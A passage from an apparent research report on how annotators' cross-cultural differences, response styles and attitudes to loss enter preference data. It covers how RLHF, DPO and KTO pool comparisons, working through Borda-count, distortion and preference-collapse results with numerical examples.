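D3CODE offers the best comparison between countries because people from eight world regions rated each comment. Regional averages ranged from 0.80, in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries, to 1.19 in Arab countries, on a scale from 0 to 4. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled for age, gender and social status, and they remained, though somewhat smaller, among participants who had received a definition of extremely offensive language.

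As with risk taking, these differences are reliable but small compared with the differences between individuals. Individual annotators accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Agreement was also low everywhere. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions. The researchers had picked many of the comments because they were likely to divide people, so everyday text would probably produce more agreement.

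Each participant also filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of them, avoiding harm to others (care) and avoiding contamination and degradation (purity), explained part of the regional differences. Their effect came mostly from how a participant compared with others in the same country. A participant who scored one point above their national average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while the national average had no significant effect. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue more generally in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a demographic label identifies a group but does not explain why any one member holds a view.

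Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with chatbot answers. Before building Community Alignment, they commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, representative of the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips, and chose between prepared answers. Some answers leaned towards religion and tradition and others towards secular reasoning. Other answers contrasted economic and physical security with self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. Topic cannot explain this spread because everyone's requests came from the same set of 60. Zhang and colleagues emphasize these divisions within countries and do not rank the countries.

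The survey also exposed a problem with the answers offered to annotators. Developers usually have a model write these answers, and 21 leading models wrote English answers that leaned heavily towards secular and self-expressive values. When a model produced four answers to a request, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one stressing security 30% of the time. Annotators who want a religious answer cannot choose one if none is offered, just as the European loss aversion survey could not detect people whose λ lay outside the range its gambles covered. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, so Zhang and colleagues used requests of this kind for Community Alignment.

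Comparisons between countries can also miss larger divisions within them. In HUMAINE, a model's rank among the 28 tested differed by an average of 2.8 places between an age group and the whole sample, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those over 54. Participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have been testing the models on different things.

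### Response styles

Two people with the same opinion can give different ratings if their response styles differ. A response style is a habit in using rating scales, such as choosing extreme ratings or tending to agree, regardless of one's opinion.

In 2006, Anne-Wil Harzing compared response styles in 26 countries and found considerable differences in how readily people agreed with statements and how often they chose the ends of a scale. These differences were related to Hofstede's measures of power distance, collectivism and uncertainty avoidance. People also chose the middle of the scale more often, and the ends less often, when the questionnaire was in English rather than their native language. PRISM and D3CODE recruited English speakers worldwide and worked in English, so some of the differences between their countries could reflect how comfortable people were with the language.

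Similar habits may affect ratings of text. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) warns that some annotators may use only the ends of a safety scale, which makes it hard to tell how serious they think a problem is. In D3CODE, participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. Native English speakers are unlikely to understand English comments less often, so the difference probably reflects a greater willingness to admit confusion. In HUMAINE, the share of comparisons ending in a tie rose from 9.7% among the youngest adults to 12.5% among the oldest. Older people may be more reluctant to pick a winner, or they may see less difference between the chatbots.

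Kirk and colleagues use two imaginary participants to show why scores are hard to compare between people. One scores two answers 75 and 70, and the other gives the same answers 20 and 5. The second person may be a harsh marker, or may come from a community that all the models serve badly. Researchers can rescale each person's scores to a common average, but if the models do serve that community badly, rescaling hides it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate the two explanations. In PRISM, raw and rescaled scores gave the same overall ranking of models, because each participant scored several models and a harsh marker lowered the scores of all of them.

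Harsh raters skew the ratings more when annotators give each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. Suppose two groups read four pieces of advice and agree exactly on how likely each is to be wrong. Group A gives a thumbs down when that likelihood exceeds 60%, and group B when it exceeds 40%.

| Answer | Chance of being wrong, according to both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Up | Up |
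| 2 | 45% | Up | Down |
| 3 | 55% | Up | Down |
| 4 | 80% | Down | Down |

Group A rejects one answer in four and group B rejects three in four, although both groups hold the same opinion of every answer. A developer who saw only the labels might conclude that group B disliked the model. If both groups compared the answers in pairs instead, they would make the same choices, always preferring the answer they doubted less.

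A difference in λ could produce the same labels. Suppose that good advice leaves a user 100 units better off and wrong advice leaves them 100 units worse off. An annotator who judges advice like a bet, with linear value and no distortion of probabilities, approves of an answer with a chance d of being wrong when

100(1 − d) > 100λd

which means that d must be below 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 2/3, the limit is 60%, as in group A. With λ = 1.5, it is 40%, as in group B. The thumbs alone therefore cannot show whether group B has a stricter labelling habit or a greater aversion to losses.

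The right pair of answers could show whether two groups differ in how strictly they label or in λ, the weight they give to losses. Suppose one answer is safe and changes nothing, while the other has an even chance of leaving the user 100 better or 100 worse off. If the groups differ only in how bad an answer must be to get a thumbs down, they will choose the same answer. If they differ in λ, group A will value the risky answer at 50 − 33 = 17 and choose it, while group B will value it at 50 − 75 = −25 and choose the safe one. Pairwise comparisons therefore remove the effect of labeling strictness from the data, but not the effect of attitudes to loss.

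### When a model does the judging

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge answers. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential version called Constitutional AI. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers using a short list of written principles. It then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. The AI judged only harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

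Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It replaces a list of separate principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. According to the company, Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of answers. Anthropic's staff wrote it, although the company has experimented with public consultation.

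Written principles can settle questions about risk that would otherwise depend on annotators. Claude's constitution says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one in a million people asking could use the answer to harm others. It also treats needless caution as a real drawback. Together, these passages guide how the model weighs a possible loss against a likely gain. Readers can see and dispute this guidance, unlike the unstated attitudes of 40 contractors, but it reflects the attitudes of a few people at one company.

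The judge's training also matters, because a general principle such as "Avoid needless caution" does not define how much doubt is too much. The judge fills that gap with what it learned from human writing and, often, from earlier human ratings. Judges also make mistakes when the instructions are fairly specific. Zhang and colleagues asked a judge based on GPT-4o which of two PRISM answers better matched a stated value. It agreed with hand-made labels 86% of the time for secular versus traditional values, and 78% of the time for self-expression versus security.

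Replacing human raters with an AI judge can also change which answers score highly. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which people were less sensitive to errors and favoured answers that shared their stance, while advanced models put more weight on correctness and harmlessness. A developer who switches to an AI judge may therefore get a more accurate model, and one that is more cautious than its users would choose.

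### Do annotators' attitudes to risk affect their ratings?

None of these datasets measures annotators' λ or risk aversion alongside their ratings, and no other public dataset seems to. PRISM records people's backgrounds, their experience with AI, and their own descriptions of their values. DICES, Community Alignment and HUMAINE record demographic details, and Community Alignment also includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons. The link between attitudes to gambles and ratings of text is therefore inferred.

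D3CODE comes closest to measuring annotators' attitudes to fairness, because its moral questionnaire covers both equal outcomes and rewards in proportion to merit. Neither concern significantly explained the regional differences in ratings. This result is weak evidence of how annotators would judge advice on dividing an inheritance, because they rated insults and arguments on social media.

Researchers also cannot infer annotators' attitudes to risk from their ratings. PRISM's participants scored refusals about 9 points lower than other answers of similar length and format. Even someone very averse to losses could dislike a refusal because it is unhelpful, so the low scores don't show that participants tolerate risk. A direct test would be to give the same annotators gambles that mix gains and losses, then pairs of answers in which the more useful one is also more likely to do harm.

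## How many people's ratings become one score

Annotators often disagree about which answer is better, but the usual training methods give each answer a single score. They treat every judgment as if it came from one person, who has one set of preferences and sometimes makes random errors. Researchers call this the single annotator model. When some annotators feel much more strongly than others, the answer they value less on average as a group can get the higher score. Later training can then make the model give an answer almost every time, even if its score is only slightly higher. Most of the evidence comes from proofs and small experiments, which are stronger evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in commercial models.

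### From choices to scores

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference t between two answers' scores into the probability that the first answer wins. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 4 wins 98%.

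Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the training data as a list of comparisons. Each entry contains a request x, the answer the annotator preferred (y_w, for "winner") and the answer they rejected (y_l, for "loser"). Developers adjust the reward model to minimize this loss:

Loss(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A comparison adds little to the loss if the preferred answer scores much higher than the other answer, and a lot if it scores much lower.

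At this step, each entry records which answer won but not who chose it. Even if the developer had kept the annotators' names, the formula would not use them. *PEBS* (2026) points out that the resulting scores fit an average rater who may not resemble any actual annotator.

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from the starting model. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, and π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, they maximize

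average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may settle on a few high-scoring answers. The best solution is

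π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula divides scores by β, a small β magnifies the differences between them.

DPO uses this solution to skip the reward model. Solving it for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the first loss gives DPO's:

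Loss(π) = −average of log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The data are the same anonymous comparisons, and in theory the finished model is the same too. KTO also pools everyone's labels but handles contradictory ones differently.

*BA-DPO* (2026) proves that a model trained on anonymous judgments can learn a bias that all the annotators share, but cannot represent how one annotator departs from it, because it can't tell which judgments are that annotator's.

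### A cautious answer and a bold one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. Answer A advises waiting, and answer B advises leaving now. Among the annotators, 75% value A above B by 1, and 25% value B above A by 4, perhaps because they weigh possible losses differently. Each annotator chooses between the answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own values.

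1. On average, B is better. A's lead is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25.
2. Someone in the majority picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and someone in the minority with probability σ(−4) = 0.018. Together, they pick A with probability 0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.018 = 0.553.
3. The loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.553. This puts A ahead by log(0.553/0.447), or about 0.21.
4. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β = 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A are e^(0.21/0.1), or about 8.3 to 1. It gives A about 89% of the time.

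A model trained on the average values instead, with the same β, would give B about 92% of the time.

The ranking is reversed because the comparisons lose most of the information about strength of preference. Each choice counts as one vote, however much the person cares. A stronger preference only makes a person's choices more consistent, and the minority already picks B 98% of the time. If these annotators valued B above A by 100 instead of 4, A's share of the votes would fall only from 55.3% to 54.8%, and A would still win.

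The other effect comes from β. Annotators chose A only slightly more often than B, but dividing that lead by β = 0.1 made it ten times larger. At β = 1, the trained model would give A 55% of the time, matching the votes.

If annotators reliably pick the answer they value more, the pooled score follows the majority's attitude to losses, so pooling can favour either caution or boldness. In the earlier choice between a safe answer and a bold one with an even chance of leaving the user 100 better or 100 worse off, the bold answer is worth 50 − 50λ with linear value. If 75% of annotators have a λ of 0.8 and 25% have a λ of 3, the bold answer is worth 10 to the majority and −100 to the minority, so it gets 75% of the votes even though its average value is −17.5.

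### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on users' comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the information matters far more to the students who need it.

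Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to the other candidate answers. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that an answer with a higher score must have won more often. At the minimum of the loss, the win rate that the scores predict for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

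With two answers, the Borda count is simply the share of votes. With more than two, it tends to favour answers that few people strongly dislike. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with three equally common types of reader who value summaries of different lengths:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
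| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, since they win 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative. Because this margin is small, a model that starts out writing each kind of summary equally often and is trained on these comparisons with β = 0.1 would write medium summaries only 36% of the time. If it were trained on the average values instead, it would write them about 2% of the time. The loss in average value therefore comes mostly from failing to favour a better option, not from strongly favouring a worse one.

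If developers choose pairs unevenly, the ranking can change even though nobody's preferences have. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers in which raising one answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated how political groups value the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136. These results come from survey options, but language models often produce many versions of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues note that these near-copies can shift the scores in the same way.

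The assumption that any answer can have any score also matters, because a real reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first, which cannot happen with unrestricted scores.

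Developers sometimes ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. In the job example, a large enough panel would choose A nearly every time, and the data would no longer show that the vote was close.

### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

A better formula cannot fix the job example without more information. If every annotator preferred A by 0.21, A would again win 55.3% of comparisons, but it would also have the higher average value. The correct ranking would then be the opposite of the one in the job example, even though the data would be identical.

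Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always pick the answer they value more, no method that turns anonymous comparisons into scores can rank answers correctly by their average value in every population, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness, provided there are at least two answers and two types of people and the chance of choosing an answer changes smoothly with its value.

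Shirali and colleagues give a reason for maximizing average value when one model has to serve everyone, though other goals are possible. People's choices reveal only differences in how much they value the options, not absolute levels, so adding a constant to all of one type's values does not change any observable choice. They prove that only a weighted sum of the types' values gives a ranking that such additions cannot change. This excludes, for example, a rule that maximizes the value for the worst-off type. Using equal weights is a separate choice, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

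If developers know when two comparisons came from the same person, they can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct DPO's loss. If every type of person judges every pair of responses, developers can use a loss that finds the best single model exactly, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

The annotators in the job example can be treated as four equally common types, three that prefer A by 1 and one that prefers B by 4. Because choices are partly random, all four types sometimes agree, picking A 0.7% of the time and B 1.9% of the time. B wins 73% of these unanimous cases, which is odds of e to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 1, and dividing it by the number of types gives B's true average lead, 0.25. This method gets the right answer but discards the 97% of cases in which the types disagree.

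Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable when there are more than three types of rater, each following the Bradley–Terry formula, if the loss depends on the answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give them. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average their scores, which takes more computation and requires knowing each rater's type.

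### How much value pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much value is lost when an alignment method relies on comparisons. They divide the highest achievable average value by the average value of the model's answers, and call the largest ratio across all possible populations the method's distortion. A method with a distortion of 2 delivers, at worst, half the highest achievable average value.

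In the job example, if the answer each person likes less is worth 0, always giving A is worth 0.75 on average and always giving B is worth 1. A model that always gave A would have a ratio of 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

The proofs assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that there are unlimited comparisons. They also assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, but that everyone's choices are equally reliable. Write η for this reliability, so that someone picks the answer they prefer with probability σ(η × the difference in value). If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

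(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many possible answers. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at most the square of this number.

| η | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

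The guarantee gets worse when annotators more reliably pick the answer they prefer. If people choose almost at random between answers they value similarly, and consistently between answers they value differently, vote shares reveal something about the size of those differences. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, slight and strong preferences produce the same votes.

Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no scores, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. But this guarantee does not ensure the best result in every case. With only the two answers in the job example and no penalty, Nash learning would always choose A, because A wins most comparisons.

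With the penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which annotators mostly compare the first two with a popular third answer that the starting model almost never gives. The scores for the first two answers then reflect how each compares with the third, not how they compare with each other. The penalty keeps the model from moving toward the third answer, so its output depends on the scores for the first two, which may rank them wrongly.

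This result is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where developers usually take the answers that annotators compare from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. The bounds also describe the worst possible population, which may be very different from a real group of annotators.

### From a small majority to one answer

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it "preference collapse" when training virtually erases a minority's preferences. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and developers maximize the score without a penalty, the model gives that answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to the goal of maximizing the average score, which the penalty only counteracts. *Binary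 Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also predicts that a weak penalty (a small β) pushes a model towards a few answers, though it studies tasks where each answer is either valid or invalid.

Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty introduces its own bias by pulling the model towards whatever the starting model tended to write. The table shows what the formula for the best solution gives in the job example, where 55.3% of votes went to A.

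| β | A's share if the starting model gave it 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 99% | 99.8% |

The trained model matches the votes for any pair of answers only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both equally often. The starting model largely determines the output at a high β, while at a low β the trained model almost always gives the leading answer, unless the starting model almost never gave it. If the starting model never gives an answer, the trained model won't either, whatever the answer's score. Xiao and colleagues' formal result on collapse concerns this extreme case.

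In tests of two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one of two sampled answers a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This difference may overstate the problem for opinions and advice, because the probability of an exact text falls quickly with its length. A long answer can be much less likely than a short one even if the model gives both kinds of advice equally often.

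To make a language model's preferences match the reward model's, Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a term that rewards varied output. In OPT-1.3B, this produced unnatural text, because most possible strings of words are meaningless. A modified version, which kept the old penalty for unlikely text, reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in OPT-1.3B. The method prevents a small majority from becoming near-uniform output, but it does not recover how strongly people held their preferences, because the reward model still learned from pooled choices.

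A model should not always match the split in people's votes. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should not repeat in half of its answers. When a question has a correct answer and most annotators know it, a model is more accurate if it gives the majority's answer almost every time. But when people disagree because they want different things, this hides the disagreement.

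### When pooling is reasonable

Pooling provides more data for each score, which matters because individual choices are noisy. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes that combining M independent sources divides the variance by M. Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons of the two job answers and fits separate scores for the majority and the minority. The minority would supply about 25, and there is a 64% chance that all 25 would favour B. The best-fitting lead would then be infinite, although the true lead is 4. Using data from other groups to help estimate each group's scores can avoid such extremes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model annotators' disagreements, describes this approach as the most successful.

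Scarce data is a weaker excuse when each person makes many comparisons, as in Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

More data also cannot remove an error that the annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows that if working conditions shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, the shift remains in the pooled data even when the raters work independently. Hiring another 1,000 overly cautious annotators would give a more precise measure of their caution, but it would not make the model's answers any less cautious.

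Pooling does little harm when people largely agree. If everyone has the same values and differs only through random error, the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the scores rank answers properly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a related result for methods that, like Nash learning, look for answers that no alternative beats. When almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the penalty allows the model to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, even if people disagree about all the other answers.

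Even strong disagreement among raters may reduce a model's accuracy only moderately. Shirali and colleagues simulated three equally common types of user, who wanted long, short and medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on their pooled choices matched the ranking by average value on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous choices. The corresponding figures for DPO were 67.4% and 71.7%. Obtaining unanimous choices required repeatedly sampling all three types' choices for each pair until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

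There are also reasons to ignore strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking annotators how strongly they feel would bring back differences in response style. The Borda count gives everyone's comparisons similar weight, but people can still gain by misreporting which answer they prefer.

Pooled scores can rank answers correctly even when people have different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average value if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. The distribution must also meet a mild technical condition, which bell curves satisfy. Differences in taste that affect every answer about equally could come close to meeting these conditions.

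If annotators weigh possible losses in advice as they do in gambles, a high λ lowers the value of every answer that risks a loss and doesn't affect safe answers. People would then disagree more about risky answers than about safe ones, and someone who disliked one risky answer would tend to dislike the others. Pooling can still produce the right order in such cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The order is most likely to be wrong when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority, as in the job example.

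## A training formula with a built-in theory of losses and gains

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adapts its formula from prospect theory, but its standard form gives approval and disapproval equal weight, so it does not by itself make models loss averse. Differences between groups are more likely to reach the model through the labels people give and through KTO's tendency to favour the majority when people disagree.

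### From money to probabilities

Annotators who produce data for KTO can judge one answer at a time, labelling it "desirable" or "undesirable". To turn these labels into a training formula, Ethayarajh and colleagues started from the 1992 value function and made five changes:

1. The outcome is a change in probability instead of a sum of money. It is r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the log-ratio from DPO's formula, which compares the model in training with the starting model. An answer that has become twice as likely has an r of 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has an r of −0.69.
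2. The reference point, z₀, is the average r of the answers the model now gives, which equals its KL divergence from the starting model. An answer is a gain only if its r is above this average.
3. The logistic curve σ replaces the power curve. With an exponent α below 1, the power curve becomes infinitely steep at the reference point, which makes training unstable. The logistic curve has a similar S shape, so each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.
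4. A setting called β controls how quickly the curve flattens, which was α's job in the original.
5. Two weights, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones, replace the single λ.

They left out probability weighting because people never see all the answers a model might give, or how likely each one is. The value of an answer is then

v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if y is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if y is undesirable

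Training adjusts the model to raise the average value. A desirable answer gains value as the model becomes more likely to give it, and an undesirable answer gains value as the model becomes less likely to give it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe β as the degree of risk aversion. An imaginary gamble might have an even chance of landing 20 units of r above the reference point or exactly on it, for an average gain of 10. With β = 0.1, the curve gives this gamble the same value as a sure gain of 8.0. With β = 0.5, the equivalent sure gain drops to 2.2. A higher β therefore means more risk aversion over gains and, because the curve is symmetrical, more risk seeking over losses. Annotators never face such a gamble, and in practice β mainly affects how far the model moves from its starting point, as it does in DPO.

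The reference point is equally remote from anyone's experience. Calculating it exactly would require generating many answers at every training step, so developers estimate it. They match each request in a small batch with the answer to a different request, average the values of r for these pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, and add that people's idea of a typical answer would be too, because recently judged answers would influence it too much.

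### Human-aware losses

KTO belongs to a family of formulas that Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware losses, or HALOs. "Loss" here means the quantity that training minimizes, not something a person loses. A formula belongs to the family if it has the form

average of a × v(r − reference point) + constant

where a is a nonzero number and v is a curve that never falls as its input rises. The reference point has to be the average r over some set of answers, and r may be multiplied by a scaling factor.

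The proof that DPO is a human-aware loss uses the rejected answer as the reference point. The preferred answer's gain is β times its log-ratio minus β times the rejected answer's, where β is the scaling factor. Choosing v(z) = log σ(z) and a = −1 then gives exactly the DPO loss from the previous section. A similar proof covers PPO-Clip, an algorithm developers have long used to train models against a reward model.

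DPO's curve is steeper for losses than for gains. Going from 0 to −1 lowers v by 0.62, while going from 0 to 1 raises it by only 0.38, so a loss of 1 counts 1.6 times as much as an equal gain. For a loss of 2, the ratio is 2.5. KTO, which is named after Kahneman and Tversky, always has a ratio of 1 when its weights are equal, so by this measure it is less loss averse than DPO.

DPO's curve comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, and nobody fitted it to people's reactions to good and bad answers. The definition of a human-aware loss doesn't require loss aversion either, so DPO can meet it without reflecting how people feel about losses.

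Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether human-aware losses work better than other training methods. On seven models with between 1.4 billion and 30 billion parameters, they compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified version of PPO, with two other methods. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the difference was significant only in models with 13 billion parameters or more. The methods differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that resembling human valuation improves results.

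The evidence that KTO itself works is stronger. KTO matched or beat DPO across models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though it learned from labels on individual answers instead of pairs of answers. When paid workers compared each model's answers with answers from the original dataset, they preferred the KTO model's 73% of the time and the DPO model's 62%.

### Equal weights by default

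Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, says that KTO weights desirable and undesirable answers asymmetrically "to reflect human loss aversion". But the same page gives both weights a default of 1 and says they are meant to correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Similarly, Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, suggests that a thumbs-down should affect training more than a thumbs-up, but lists a default of 1.0 for both weights.

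Setting λ_D = λ_U = 1 makes KTO loss-neutral. Ethayarajh and colleagues do recommend other weights when the label counts differ. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, they suggest keeping

λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. With 100 desirable examples and 1,000 undesirable ones, for instance, a developer would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to between 10 and 15. With equal counts, λ_U/λ_D would be between 0.67 and 1. If this ratio were a person's λ, that person would be loss neutral or loss tolerant.

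The range came from experiments on models. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that it gives gains more weight because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest that giving undesirable examples more weight may work better for a task such as preventing toxic output.

They also tried different weights and values of β on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows its scores on four standard tests, with λ_U fixed at 1.

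| β | λ_D | λ_U/λ_D | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Programming (HumanEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 | 58.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 | 58.1 |
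| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 33.2 | 57.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45.0 | 51.8 | 32.7 | 58.3 |

Among the five settings with β = 0.1, equal weights scored highest on every test except programming. A ratio of 2, close to the average human λ of 1.97 in the large meta-analysis, cut the reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5. Changing β raised some test scores and lowered others.

These results provide little evidence about whether loss-averse weights would suit human users. The tests measure correct answers, not caution, and the training labels came from AI judges instead of people. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset.

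Another reason not to read λ_U/λ_D as a person's λ is that prospect theory applies λ to every outcome below the reference point, while KTO applies λ_U to every answer labelled "undesirable", whichever side of the reference point it is on. A desirable answer that the model has made less likely is below the reference point but still has the weight λ_D. The two weightings match only if training ends with every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable answer below it.

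### When 60% of people approve

Suppose that 60% of the labels on an answer are "desirable" and 40% are "undesirable". Both kinds of label act at the same point on the curve, where the slope is the same, so the net push on the answer's probability is proportional to

0.6λ_D − 0.4λ_U

The push is zero when λ_U/λ_D = 1.5. Training makes the answer more likely when the ratio is lower and less likely when it is higher. The table sets λ_D to 1 and uses published averages of people's λ as the ratio.

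| λ_U/λ_D | Where the number comes from | Push on the answer | Approval needed for an upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KTO's default | +0.20 | 50% |
| 1.31 | Walasek's team | +0.08 | 57% |
| 1.97 | Brown and colleagues | −0.19 | 66% |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | −0.30 | 69% |

A developer who wanted to build in human loss aversion would therefore push the model towards or away from this answer, depending on which study they chose. That choice would be hard to defend, because much of the gap between 1.31 and 2.25 comes from differences in method and participants, as discussed in the earlier section on loss aversion.

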